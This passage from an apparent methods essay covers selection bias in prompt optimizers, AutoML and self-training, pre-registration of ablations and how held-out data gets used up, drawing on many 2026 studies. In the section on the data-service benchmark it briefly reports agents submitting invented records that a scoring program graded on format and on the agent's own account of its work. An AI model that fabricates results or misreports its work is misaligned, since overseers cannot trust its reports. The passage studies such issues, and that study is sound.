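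Hu and Tang then pre-registered the main study, fixing five hypotheses and the design in a dated plan that they last edited 13 minutes before the first run. One hypothesis was that the Banking77 loss would recur. With eight new seeds and 600 new held-out items, the loops ended only 0.6 points below the start (standard error 0.7), and four of the eight runs lost accuracy. The earlier loss had not been statistically significant (p = 0.20), and it had stood out among several settings the researchers were exploring.

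The second study drew its examples of failures from a separate pool, while the first took them from the selection set. That change may have made the rewrites less harmful, so the result does not prove that the original loss was pure chance. The inflation did recur, at 10.3 points in the exploratory runs and 13.2 in the pre-registered ones.

### Confirming on half the items, or auditing at the end

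An obvious remedy is to split the selection set in half, choose the best candidate on one half, and accept it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other. Hu and Tang added this rule, called select-then-confirm, to their plan before the runs. With 16 items, it ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average over 32 matched pairs of runs, with a standard error of 1.2. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement. On TREC with the 7B model, select-then-confirm did worse in all eight pairs, by 6.4 points on average.

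Each half has only eight items, which is too few to choose changes well or to recognize good ones. In the eight 7B runs on TREC, the rule accepted 10 changes, while greedy acceptance accepted 19. The rule accepted fewer harmful changes but also rejected improvements. The confirming half is also no longer fresh data once it has been used to accept a change. The final scores were still inflated by 10 to 18 points.

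Select-then-confirm looked better when the researchers tested single decisions on newly drawn items. In that test, greedy decisions made with 16 items lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points on average, and select-then-confirm avoided this loss. A rule can therefore improve a single decision without improving a 20-round search that reuses the same items.

Extra items can also be used to check the result of the search without changing the search. Hu and Tang used 64 audit items that had played no part in selection to score only the starting instruction and the one in place after 19 rounds. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-item loop uses on its candidates. Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the gain measured on the selection set was 10.8 points too high on average, while the gain measured on the audit set had no average bias.

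Single audits were still imprecise. Their root-mean-square error was 5.7 points, down from 15.5 for the selection score, but the average true gain was only 6.2 points. The remaining error is mostly sampling noise. If two instructions disagree on a fifth of the items (q = 0.2), √(q/n) gives an error of 5.6 points for an audit set of n = 64 items. Doubling the audit set to 128 items reduced the root-mean-square error to 4.4 points.

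### Two widely used prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang's loop is a research tool, so they repeated the measurement with two existing programs that search for better prompts. GEPA examines failures, rewrites the prompt, and returns the candidate that scores best on a validation set, which is its selection set. MIPROv2 first writes a pool of instructions, then searches among them. In the table, "measured" means the gain on the validation set and "held-out" means the gain on the 600 other items. Each figure is in percentage points, averaged over five seeds.

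| Optimizer and starting prompt | Task | Measured, 16 items | Held-out | Measured, 256 items | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, already optimized | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, already optimized | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
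| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation items, GEPA's validation scores overstated its gains by 19 to 27 points, so the validation score is a poor guide to how much a prompt has improved. This does not discredit the gains that GEPA's developers published, because they used separate test sets.

A small validation set did not make GEPA's prompts worse. GEPA had a fixed budget of scored attempts, so with 16 items it could try about ten times as many candidates as with 256. The wider search apparently made up for the poorer measurements. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions in both cases, and the larger set helped it. Its held-out gain on TREC doubled and was higher in all five seeds. A developer on a limited budget may have good reasons to search with few items, as long as the reported gain is measured on different items.

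Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found a similar gap in a more complex system. They used GEPA on an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations, and scored the reports from 0 to 1. The best prompt gained 0.202 on 24 validation tasks and 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks. With two more seeds, the validation gains were 0.290 and 0.147, and the held-out gains were 0.130 and 0.112, respectively. The gap between validation and held-out gains ranged from 0.035 to 0.160 for one method on one task, so a single search is weak evidence of how large the bias usually is.

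Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflated score to selection on a small set with noisy scores, which came from other language models acting as judges. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, even though nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers copied from the 24 training questions. The prompt gained only 0.090 on those same questions, about as much as on new topics, and the validation tasks shared no topics with the training tasks.

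Some gaps are much smaller. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items. Other gaps are large enough to reverse the conclusion. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), one search gained 15.6 points on the selection items but lost 3.2 on held-out items. The gains from two other searches in the same study, both on math problems, carried over to new items.

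### An engine that chose on its test data

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, investigated a mistake in Orcetra, their own AutoML engine. An AutoML engine tries many standard prediction models on a table of data and returns the best. They had compared Orcetra with two established engines, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 public datasets, with a nominal limit of 60 seconds for each. Orcetra won on 57.1% of the datasets.

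The comparison had two faults. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test split and reported the best score, while the other systems chose their models on training data and used the test split once. Orcetra also checked the elapsed time only between candidates, so it ran for a median of 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon.

Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and reran the comparison on 143 of the datasets. This time, Orcetra chose its model on a separate validation split, an outside process enforced the time limit, and every engine had an equal share of the computer. Orcetra's win rate on these datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. It still had the most wins, but its advantage over either rival could easily have been due to chance.

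Selection on the test data explains only a small part of that fall. Zhang and Zhao scored the same search in two ways on 104 datasets. Orcetra won on 37.5% of them when they chose the candidate with the best test score and on 32.7% when they chose the one with the best validation score, a difference of 4.8 percentage points, or five datasets. Choosing by test score could not have lowered the win rate, because no candidate can beat the best test score, so only the size of the difference is uncertain.

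Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the remaining fall to unequal computing time. FLAML's win rate on the rerun datasets rose from 11.2% to 28.0% once it had its fair share of computing time, which supports this explanation. But in an earlier comparison with a 30-second limit, where the median running times were almost equal, Orcetra had still beaten FLAML on 78.4% of datasets. They did not repeat that comparison with the faults corrected, so it is still unclear how much each cause contributed to the fall.

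The selection bias averaged 0.27 percentage points of accuracy on the classification datasets, about a fifth of the 1.30 points given by the shortcut σ√(2 ln K). The gap arises partly because much of the noise was common to all the candidates, as with the leaderboard scores discussed earlier. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since the shortcut compares the winner with an average candidate, while Zhang and Zhao compared it with one already chosen for doing well on the validation split.

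The bias also varied across datasets. It was zero on two thirds of them, usually because the same model scored best on both splits, and it reached 3.25 points on one. The average of 0.27 points could still decide many comparisons between nearly equal competitors, because Orcetra's median lead over its better rival had been 0.10 points.

A broader study, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), reanalyzed a large collection of searches over model settings and found a similar pattern. The harm was usually mild, but in about 10% of cases the setting that looked best did worse on new data than the default or the first setting tried.

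### Apparent gains in a model that has not changed

Some apparent improvement can appear without any search. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied self-training, in which a language model learns from its own answers. To see how much of the improvement was real, they compared it with a measured null, which they obtained by running an unchanged copy of the model through the same evaluation and calculating the same statistic. Any gain the unchanged copy shows must be noise, so the measured null gives a noise floor for that particular statistic.

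One such statistic counts the problems that a model solves only after training. The original and trained models each try 60 competition math problems, 128 times per problem. A problem counts as newly reached if the original model never solves it and the trained model solves it at least once.

When the researchers evaluated the original model a second time, it "newly reached" seven of the 25 problems it had failed to reach the first time, a rate of 28%. It found only one correct answer in 128 tries for each of the seven. They then compared eleven evaluations of the original model in all 110 ordered pairs, and the average rate was 17.6%. One self-training method scored 16.7%, 19.2% and 36.4% with three seeds, and another scored 32.0%. Noise could therefore account for about half of the two higher rates and nearly all of the two lower ones. Training on answers from a stronger model gave 54.5%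 to 66.7%, well above the average rate from noise alone.

The statistic itself selects problems on which the original model did badly, even though nobody chose the best of several models here. Some of those failures were bad luck, as some are when developers rerun only the tasks that an agent failed. Requiring two correct answers instead of one removed all seven false gains from the first comparison, but the rate of false gains over all 110 pairs was still 5.8%. With only four evaluations of the unchanged model, the estimate could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, so a null also needs enough repetitions.

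Comparing one answer per problem before training with one after is more familiar, but it has the same weakness. When the unchanged model was tested twice on 200 math problems, it appeared to learn six and forget nine, even with random sampling turned off. This happened mainly because the computer processed many requests together, which slightly alters the calculations.

Noise sometimes explains less. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, Xu, Yan and colleagues estimated each problem's solve rate from 128 tries and counted only clear changes. Two self-training methods learned 149 and 145 problems and lost 106 and 88, while the unchanged model appeared to learn about ten and lose about eight. By that measure, most of the gains and losses on these problems were real.

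### Why the answers differ so much

The number of items explains much of the gap between Hu and Tang's results and Orcetra's. A score near 75% has a standard error of 10.8 points on 16 items, about 19 times the 0.56 points on 6,000 items, the median size of Orcetra's classification test splits. If Orcetra's bias of 0.27 points grew in proportion to the standard error, it would be about five points on 16 items, still well short of Hu and Tang's 13 to 20.

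The best-of-K formula also indicates how quickly more items should help. Written in terms of the noise specific to each candidate and the spread s of the true effects, it becomes

overstatement = κ_K × e_own² / √(s² + e_own²)

When the candidates hardly differ, quadrupling the number of items halves the overstatement. When real differences are much larger than the noise, the overstatement is proportional to e_own², so quadrupling the items cuts it to a quarter. Going from 16 items to 256 should therefore reduce it by a factor of between 4 and 16. In the four settings of Hu and Tang's main study, it fell by factors of roughly 4 to 13. The agreement is only loose, since the formula assumes one choice on fresh items. The expected overstatement of 2.6 points in the earlier example of ten memory notes and 200 tasks also falls within the 1 to 5 points that they measured with 256 items.

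The inflation also depends on how much the candidates disagree. Rewriting an instruction can change the result on up to a fifth of the items, while Orcetra's candidates often learned similar patterns from the same table. For image classifiers, Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one point of the truth. For models fixed in advance, the standard calculation allows about 257,000, and accounting for the models' similarity raises that number about fourfold.

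Hu and Tang's figures may be too low for a coding agent with a selection set of the same size. They had their models always give the most likely answer, which keeps random variation low, and an agent's runs may vary much more. They also did not test agents or programming tasks.

More rounds increase the inflation, but by less and less. In the 16-item loops, the inflation relative to the starting instruction averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds four to ten, and 13.6 after that. With 256 items, the averages were 0.0, 0.7 and 1.7. In Orcetra's searches, the bias was 0.11 points after two candidates, 0.13 after ten and 0.27 after 80.

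Drawing a new selection set for every round does not necessarily produce a better system. Hu and Tang tried this in one exploratory setting with 64 items and three seeds. The loops with new sets accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 for the loops that reused one set, but their held-out gain was smaller (14.4 points against 21.3). When most proposals are harmful, each new set gives them another chance to score well by luck, without the lock-in that keeps them out when one set is reused. The comparison was small, and the loops with new sets also had fewer valid candidates to choose from.

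How much of the measured gain is luck depends on how much the candidates really differ. When GEPA started from one sentence on TREC with 16 validation items, there were large improvements to find, and 59% of the measured gain was false. When it started from a prompt it had already optimized, the overstatement was about as large in points (23.4 instead of 26.5) but made up 94% of the measured gain. Hu and Tang's own loop behaved similarly when it started from a competent instruction on TREC with 16 items. It measured a gain of 14.8 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Hu and Tang ran eight seeds for this test, adding four after seeing the results of the first four, and they treat the combined tests as exploratory.

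Developers usually run ablations on systems they have already improved many times. The baseline already includes the large, easy gains, and the components still under test tend to differ by a few points at most. With a small selection set, the best of them can appear to produce a large gain that is almost entirely due to luck.

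## How is a confirmatory ablation fixed in advance?

To run a confirmatory ablation, researchers write down every choice that could change the result, freeze that document, and only then compare the two versions on new data. Vague wording leaves some of those choices open. If the developers of the coding agent write only that "the failure list improves performance", they can decide later what counts as performance, which tasks to leave out and how small a gain to call an improvement.

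### A sample plan

The failure list, the memory note's record of failed commands, still needs a confirmatory test, because the developers have tried it only on the tasks that gave them the idea. A plan might look like this:

| Choice | What the developers write down |
|---|---|
| Origin | Idea taken from transcripts of 100 development tasks, where removing the list cost five points. Two wordings tried. |
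| Hypothesis | The agent solves more tasks with the list than without it. |
| Component | The exact instruction that tells the agent to keep the list, copied in full. |
| Baseline | The same agent and note with that instruction deleted and nothing in its place. Same model version, settings, token budget and time limit. |
| Items | 800 tasks from projects that nobody on the team has used, listed in a file. |
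| Seeds | One run per version on each task, with the seeds listed in the same file. |
| Primary metric | Share of tasks on which the agent's code passes all the hidden tests. |
| Exclusions | Before any agent runs, drop tasks whose reference solution fails. After that, drop nothing. A crash or timeout counts as unsolved. |
| Test | Exact McNemar test, two-sided, 5% level, with a 95% interval for the difference. |
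| Smallest effect that matters | Three points. A smaller gain would not pay for the longer requests. |
| Decision rule | Keep the list if p is below 0.05 and the gain is at least three points. Drop it if the whole interval lies below three points. Otherwise call the result inconclusive. |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 800 pairs. Nobody calculates the difference before then. |
| Other analyses | All exploratory. |

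McNemar's test is a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores the tasks that both versions solve or both fail, and gives the probability that a fair coin would split the remaining tasks at least as unevenly as observed.

Some of these entries guard against problems that are easy to miss. The component itself may cause crashes. For example, a failure list makes each request longer, so more runs could hit the token limit, and leaving those runs out would hide a real drawback of the list. The stopping rule matters because developers who checked the result after every 100 tasks, and stopped once p fell below 0.05, would have eight opportunities to succeed by luck.

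The number of tasks should come from a power calculation, which estimates how many a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. If the two versions disagree on 20% of the 800 tasks, the standard error is 1.6 points. The test would detect a true effect of five points nearly nine times in ten, but an effect of three points about half the time.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template with similar entries for studies of how agents behave. Researchers include their prompts word for word and disclose how many prompts and models they tried while preparing the study. They also record the exact model version and the date of access, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

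Once the plan is complete, the developers save it as a commit, a dated snapshot in the project's version history. They can also compute the plan's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. They should freeze the analysis code along with the plan. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of agents that modify themselves, the script that produced the verdict did not match the rule in the plan. The researchers corrected the script 42 seconds after committing the verdict, and had to explain that the rule was two days older than the result.

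### Where the templates come from

Plans of this kind have long been used in medicine and became common in psychology in the 2010s, but were rare in machine learning. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, searched the main archive of papers on language technology and found only four papers that mentioned pre-registration. They proposed questions for researchers to answer before a study, such as which parameter settings they will use, how they will split the data and how they will test each hypothesis. For error analysis, where researchers read a system's mistakes, the questions include which errors they expect to find and how they will choose the outputs to read.

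Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, split the plan into two parts because developers cannot describe a finished model before building it. Researchers fix the problem, data, metrics and baselines before training. After choosing a model but before opening the test data, they record the model's details, any earlier access to the test data and any changes to the first part. This scheme suits ablations well because the component being tested often takes its final form only during development.

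Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the form in 90-minute sessions. The task was to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students treated the form as a list of options rather than a commitment. One wanted to register two ways of framing the problem, and others named a metric without saying how they would average it over classes. One student had registered a simple way of filling in missing answers and later thought of a better one, but kept to the plan.

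When the researchers asked the six students what they would do if test accuracy came out lower than expected, three described steps that would reuse the test data. Five of the six still saw benefits in the method. A study this small can show where a form confuses people, but not whether registered results hold up better.

A plan can contradict itself. In the plan for *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), which reproduces and extends a published system's results, one clause exempted the reproduction from the freeze, but a higher-priority rule barred anyone from opening the test set until every choice was final. The researchers ran the reproduction first, disclosed the conflict, and listed every later use of the test set.

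### A reminder for a coding agent

In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) tested a component much like the memory note. The agent was a small version of Google's Gemma 4 model running in a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools and control code that lets a language model act as an agent. When the conversation grew too long, the harness compacted it, and the agent lost what it had found earlier. In the treated version, the harness then added the last finding back to the conversation. This finding was up to 15 lines from a helper agent that explored the code. The harness also restored any notes the agent had written, but the agent almost never wrote any.

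Renor checked whether the reference solutions to 129 public programming tasks passed their tests. At first 37 did, and after repairs to the software environments 105 did. Renor drew 48 of those 105 tasks with a fixed random seed. Sixteen ran on machines from the cloud company Modal and 32 on Kaggle, a data-science competition platform. The primary outcome was the share of tasks solved, counting every run whether or not the reminder had worked as intended.

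Renor changed the plan before the results came in and logged the changes with their times. The agent was originally supposed to ask for its own notes, but it wrote none in six trial runs, so Renor switched to automatic reminders, a fallback already in the plan. The primary outcome later departed from the registered plan too. Its final form pools the two sets of machines and counts only the first run of each task. Renor fixed it five minutes before committing the first results, which is weak evidence that the choice was blind, because people can see results before they commit them. The choice seems to have mattered little, since a registered alternative that averaged all available runs also showed a small, non-significant gain.

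| Tasks | Solved with reminder | Solved without | Only with / only without | Difference in points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 48 | 29 | 25 | 5 / 1 | +8.3 (−2.1 to 18.3) | 0.22 |
| Extension, 50 | 18 | 23 | 1 / 6 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.7) | 0.125 |
| All 98 | 47 | 48 | 6 / 7 | −1.0 (−8.3 to 6.3) | 1.0 |

The first 48 tasks favored the reminder, but only six distinguished the two versions, and those split five to one. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. After seeing this result, Renor registered an extension with its own primary test before running any of the 50 new tasks on a third set of machines. The difference changed sign. Renor makes no confirmatory claim for the combined figure, because the decision to continue depended on the first result. This problem doesn't affect the extension when it is analyzed alone.

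Renor also ran the version without the reminder twice on the first 48 tasks. Nine tasks (19%) had different outcomes in the two runs, although the system was the same. The second run solved all five tasks that had seemed to need the reminder. With that much noise, 48 pairs are enough to reliably detect only effects of about 18 points or more.

The study also includes a small internal replication. On the 16 Modal tasks, Renor noticed that six runs with the reminder leaked raw reasoning into their output, compared with none without it (p = 0.0088). The agent with the reminder also seemed to need more compactions before it first submitted a solution. Renor froze both hypotheses as code before reading any Kaggle results from runs with the reminder. On the 32 Kaggle tasks, five runs leaked reasoning with the reminder and five without it, and the difference in compactions was not significant (p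 = 0.16). The software that served the model on Modal is a more likely cause of the leaks than the reminder.

An appendix lists 23 further tests, all labeled post hoc. Five have p-values below 0.05, each on only one set of machines, and none remains significant after correction for 23 tests. If Renor had published only those five, readers could not have known about the other 18.

One of Renor's registered measures was the number of repeated actions per compaction, but in a few runs the agent got stuck and submitted the same solution hundreds of times, which dominated the count. The registered measure showed no effect. Excluding those extra submissions made the results look somewhat better for the reminder, but this analysis was post hoc and its two statistical checks disagreed, so Renor did not call it a finding.

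Overall, the reminder made no measurable difference, though the combined interval includes gains of up to about six points. The harness had something to restore at only 47% of compactions on Modal and 65% on Kaggle, so a reminder that always appeared might do better.

### Letting the software enforce the plan

Researchers can forget a plan or drift from it, so some teams use software to check that they follow it. The tool in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) will not run an experiment if the protocol file differs from the committed version. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a study of automated searches for trading strategies, automated tests confirm that each version differs from its reference only in the component the plan names, a check that suits ablations especially well.

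In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) reports three studies of neural networks trained on simulated fluid flow and locks the test data in the second and third. The data loader opens a test set only if the plan is committed and unmodified and the request comes from the frozen evaluation script. Modgil also committed a hash of every trained model beforehand, so that nobody could swap in a better one later. Someone who writes such a lock can also remove it, so it protects mainly against accidents and temptation.

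The second study included what amounts to an ablation. Modgil added a regularizer, an extra term in the training objective, and measured how much it reduced the prominence of one physical quantity in the network's internal representation. The plan required a drop of at least 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, in both of two kinds of network. The drops were 0.34 and 0.15, so the hypothesis failed. On the same test data, the second kind of network would have passed with the random seeds from the exploratory stage, which gave a drop of 0.26. New test items alone would therefore have given a misleading answer, because the exploratory result also depended on a lucky choice of seeds.

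Modgil tags every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. The tag depends on when someone chose the analysis, so an unplanned analysis of confirmatory data still counts as post hoc. In the third study, the planned method worked for three of five networks, one short of the required four. Modgil later noticed that at least one of two methods worked for each of the five. Modgil tags that result post hoc and leaves the verdict unchanged, because accepting either method gives every network two chances to succeed.

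*The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how to select code for a model that repairs software, instead grades the evidence for when the researchers designed each arm. An arm counts as pre-registered only if they committed its design before any of its data existed. If they committed it on the day they first saw the main result, they use a weaker label. They also withdrew an earlier draft's reference to a pre-registration that never existed.

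### Departing from the plan, then following it

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, show how much a departure from the registered plan can matter. In their study, agents download records from a simulated data service that produces errors and duplicates. The researchers registered the hypothesis that difficulties that increase as the agent progresses do more harm than constant difficulties of the same average strength. They planned to let the model make all the decisions itself and to grade the final submission with the benchmark's usual scoring program.

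In the first run, Zhang and colleagues used a different setup. The harness handled most of the task, and the score measured how many of the correct records the agent had fetched. None of the three models showed an effect, but they could hardly have shown one, because duplicates could not change this score and the model's only decision was whether to skip a page after an error, which no model did in 120 attempts. Zhang and colleagues disclosed the change. Under their own rules, it made the run exploratory, but elsewhere in the paper they still call the run the pre-registered result.

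They then reran the study as planned, with 20 attempts per condition. Two models showed no significant effect. GPT-5 scored 0.011 lower on a 0-to-1 scale under mounting difficulties (p = 0.034). The plan required an effect in at least one advanced reasoning model, so GPT-5's result counted as confirmation. But the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the same submissions with the correct records. The scoring program graded format and the agent's own account of its work, and it gave invented records the same score as correct ones.

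The planned test therefore confirmed an effect on a score that did not measure correctness. Fixing a metric in advance prevents researchers from choosing it based on the results, but does not make it a good metric. A decision rule that any one of several models can satisfy is also more likely to be met by chance.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that researchers can run an experiment in secret and write the plan afterwards. Vaccaro notes that another run with an AI agent may take seconds and cost pennies, while a secret trial with human participants would be slow and expensive. In a simulation with 2,430 reasonable designs for one experiment, the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could try several and register whichever worked. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that nothing prevents such fraud. Jessica Hullman calls pre-registration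 "an honor system" in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the PhD-student study she co-wrote.

Researchers can close part of this gap by using data that did not exist when they registered. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), a study of predictive models in biology, took its random seeds from a public service that publishes a new random number every 30 seconds. The registered plan specified a number that would be published at least two minutes after the start of the minute in which the registry recorded the plan, so nobody could have tried those seeds beforehand. For an ablation on a fixed benchmark, this prevents researchers from choosing seeds they already know are favorable, but not tasks, since a secret trial with other seeds would use the same tasks. If the seeds also generate the tasks, or draw them from a large pool, the method guards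 against choosing favorable tasks too. A secret trial on different tasks would then be ordinary exploration, and the only problem would be the failure to report it.

Even an honest plan may be hard to date, because many researchers keep theirs in a private repository, where the dates come from their own computers and anyone with access can alter them. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of language models that recommend nonexistent software packages, logs 20 dated changes in detail but describes its commit times as "self-attested". *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) likewise notes that publishing the plans later cannot prove when they were written.

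Publicly dating a plan takes little effort. In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a re-evaluation of methods for detecting anomalies, the researchers registered hashes of their files with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, at four points in the project. The plan stayed private until the paper appeared, and readers can now check it against the dated hash. The registration shows only that the file existed by that date, not whether the experiment had already begun. Readers still have to rely on private records for follow-up work done after the last registration.

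Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, worry more about how preregistration would affect science if everyone complied. They present their arguments as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One fears that researchers will choose safe, predictable hypotheses, and cites a study that discovered unexpected patterns in how a model transfers knowledge between languages. The other replies that such work is exploratory and needs no plan. Søgaard and colleagues recommend registration only where a false positive could do serious harm, as in medical or legal systems, because mistakes elsewhere in the field do little harm and other researchers soon correct them.

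This objection has some merit against a rule that every study must have a plan, but much less against confirmatory ablations, because developers can explore freely and then register one claim about one component. However, if journals and conferences rewarded only registered work, researchers would have a reason to explore less.

Researchers may also write a plan too late for it to be neutral. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) describes the plan for the third study in a series, which reused the models from the earlier studies. Researchers in that position have a good idea of what the results will be. That alone does not bias the test, since researchers usually choose a component for confirmation because an earlier result was promising. A chance result in the old data does not carry over to new data, and in this study the researchers kept the replication and test items sealed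 until after the freeze. They also classed in advance all the main comparisons on one benchmark as exploratory. The greater risk is that people who know the likely result will choose a threshold they expect to pass. A threshold based on the extra resources the component uses, like the three points in the sample plan, is harder to adjust to suit the expected result.

### Registered reports

In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before the results exist. The researchers submit their question, hypotheses and methods, and revise them until the reviewers are satisfied. The journal then promises to publish the study, whatever it finds, if the researchers carry it out as agreed. The researchers can still depart from the plan, but they must say where.

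Psychology journals adopted this format to counter publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results and leave the rest unpublished. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, recommend it to machine learning partly because experiments are expensive, and reviewers can catch a design error before anyone has paid for the computing. A reviewer might have caught the problem with Zhang and colleagues' scoring program. The format is still rare in machine learning. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 for papers that reviewers assessed before the results were known, and van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no journal in language technology that offered registered reports.

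Søgaard and colleagues doubt that biased reviewers are the main reason for the shortage of negative results. They argue that one good result shows that a technique can help, but showing that it never helps would require testing every reasonable version of it. This is true of broad claims, but an ablation usually concerns one component in one system, so a precise null result is informative and worth publishing.

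Registered reports also require reviewers to assess a study twice, and reviewers cannot tell whether the authors have already run it. But the format would improve the ablations that reviewers request, because reviewers would request them before there were any results, and the decision to publish would not depend on their outcome.

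## When does a dataset count as untouched?

The plan for testing the failure list calls for 800 tasks from projects that nobody on the team has used. However, the language model may have been trained on the projects' code, and other researchers may have spent years improving agents on those tasks. A confirmatory ablation needs items that did not influence the choice of component, and a set of such items can usually serve this purpose only once. Studies that rebuilt famous test sets found that heavy reuse did little harm to the ranking of whole models, but this is only weak evidence that a one-point gain from a single component can be trusted.

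### Untouched by whom?

Researchers touch a dataset when they read its items or see its scores and then decide something about the component. A search procedure can also touch a dataset without anyone looking at it. Orcetra, the AutoML engine that picked models by their test scores, would have had the same bias even if its developers had never opened a test file.

If a language model's training data included a benchmark's problems and solutions, the model may recall answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination, and it can raise scores even if nobody has used the benchmark to select anything.

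Other researchers' work can also use up a dataset. Suppose another team keeps a failure list because it raises the score on a popular benchmark, and the developers take the idea from that team's paper. If the developers then test the list on the same benchmark, they are reusing the selection set, even though they have never run anything on it themselves.

Developers can track which data they and their search software have used. But they usually can't inspect the model's training data, and they can only guess how much of a borrowed idea's success on a popular benchmark was luck.

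### Four degrees of freshness

| What is new | Example for the failure list | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | Rerun the 100 development tasks | Luck in the runs | Luck in the items, and any tailoring to them |
| A reserved split of the same benchmark | Use tasks set aside before development began | Also the luck in the development items and the tailoring to them | Memorized items, other people's choices on the benchmark, quirks of its design |
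| A new set made by the same recipe | Collect new tasks in the same way, after the model's training ended | Also memorized items and the field's past choices on the old ones | Quirks of the recipe and the scoring |
| A different benchmark or domain | Use another kind of task with another scoring method | Also the quirks of the recipe | Real differences between the two kinds of task |

New seeds are the cheapest option. They help because a measured effect contains two kinds of luck:

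measured effect = true effect + luck in the items + luck in the runs

In the example of ten memory notes, the winner's measured gain averaged 4.6 points and its true gain 2.1. Suppose items and runs contributed equally to the noise specific to each note. If the developers rerun the winner and the baseline on the same 200 tasks with new seeds, the gain will average 3.3 points, so the rerun removes only half of the overstatement. If the agent always gives the same output for the same input, new seeds remove none of it. Changing both the items and the seeds is safer, because new items alone can also mislead. For example, Modgil's regularizer would have passed on new data with the old seeds.

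The items in a reserved split are chosen at random, so if the gain shrinks there, the developers can rule out a systematic difference in difficulty.

A new dataset reflects the habits of the person or model that made it. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) examines a benchmark in which systems match math problems with versions rewritten by a language model. Systems trained on pairs made with a similar recipe gained a lead, but part of it disappeared on real duplicates that no language model had written. Generating new rewrites with the benchmark's own recipe removed less than a quarter of the gap.

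A different benchmark avoids that problem but makes a failed replication harder to interpret. If the failure list doesn't help there, the original gain may have been luck, or the list may suit only the original kind of task. To check the original claim, developers should therefore start with a reserved split or a new dataset built the same way as the original.

### How held-out items leak

Near-duplicates are the easiest leak to overlook. In *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, Kooklan (2026) checked a public benchmark of 35 ultrasound images against the images used to train an existing measurement tool. For 26 of the 35, the training data contained an image of the same tissue. On the nine without a detected match, Kooklan's method had a lower error than the tool (0.213 against 0.263), but nine images are too few to establish a difference.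 Programming tasks from the same project can overlap similarly, so the sample plan keeps whole projects out of development.

Seeing only the total score can also leak information. Kaggle splits each competition's test data into a public part, used to score submissions during the contest, and a private part, used to decide the winner. Entrants see only one number for each submission. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which the team leading the public ranking had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise that number, and finished eighth. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, note that such feedback can bias the public score even though the answers stay hidden.

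This feedback can also lead entrants to submit the wrong model. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the model with the best public score, 0.856, scored only 0.832 on the private data, while a model with a middling public score reached 0.860.

Developers can also bias a replication by their choice of benchmark. Suppose they try a useless component on five benchmarks of 200 tasks each, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and don't report the trials. On average, the best of the five results will show a gain of about 3.7 points. If they then report that benchmark as the replication, they repeat the original mistake, selecting among benchmarks instead of components. They may not need to run anything to do this, because published results often show where similar components do well. Naming the benchmark in the plan doesn't help if they tried it beforehand, so they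 should also report every benchmark they tried.

Benchmark items in the training data affect an ablation less predictably, because they can shrink or inflate a component's measured benefit. If the model has memorized the fixes for 30% of the tasks, it will solve those tasks with or without the failure list, so a list that adds five points on new tasks would add only 3.5. But an instruction to state the project's name and version might raise the score by helping the model recall memorized fixes, while doing nothing for new projects.

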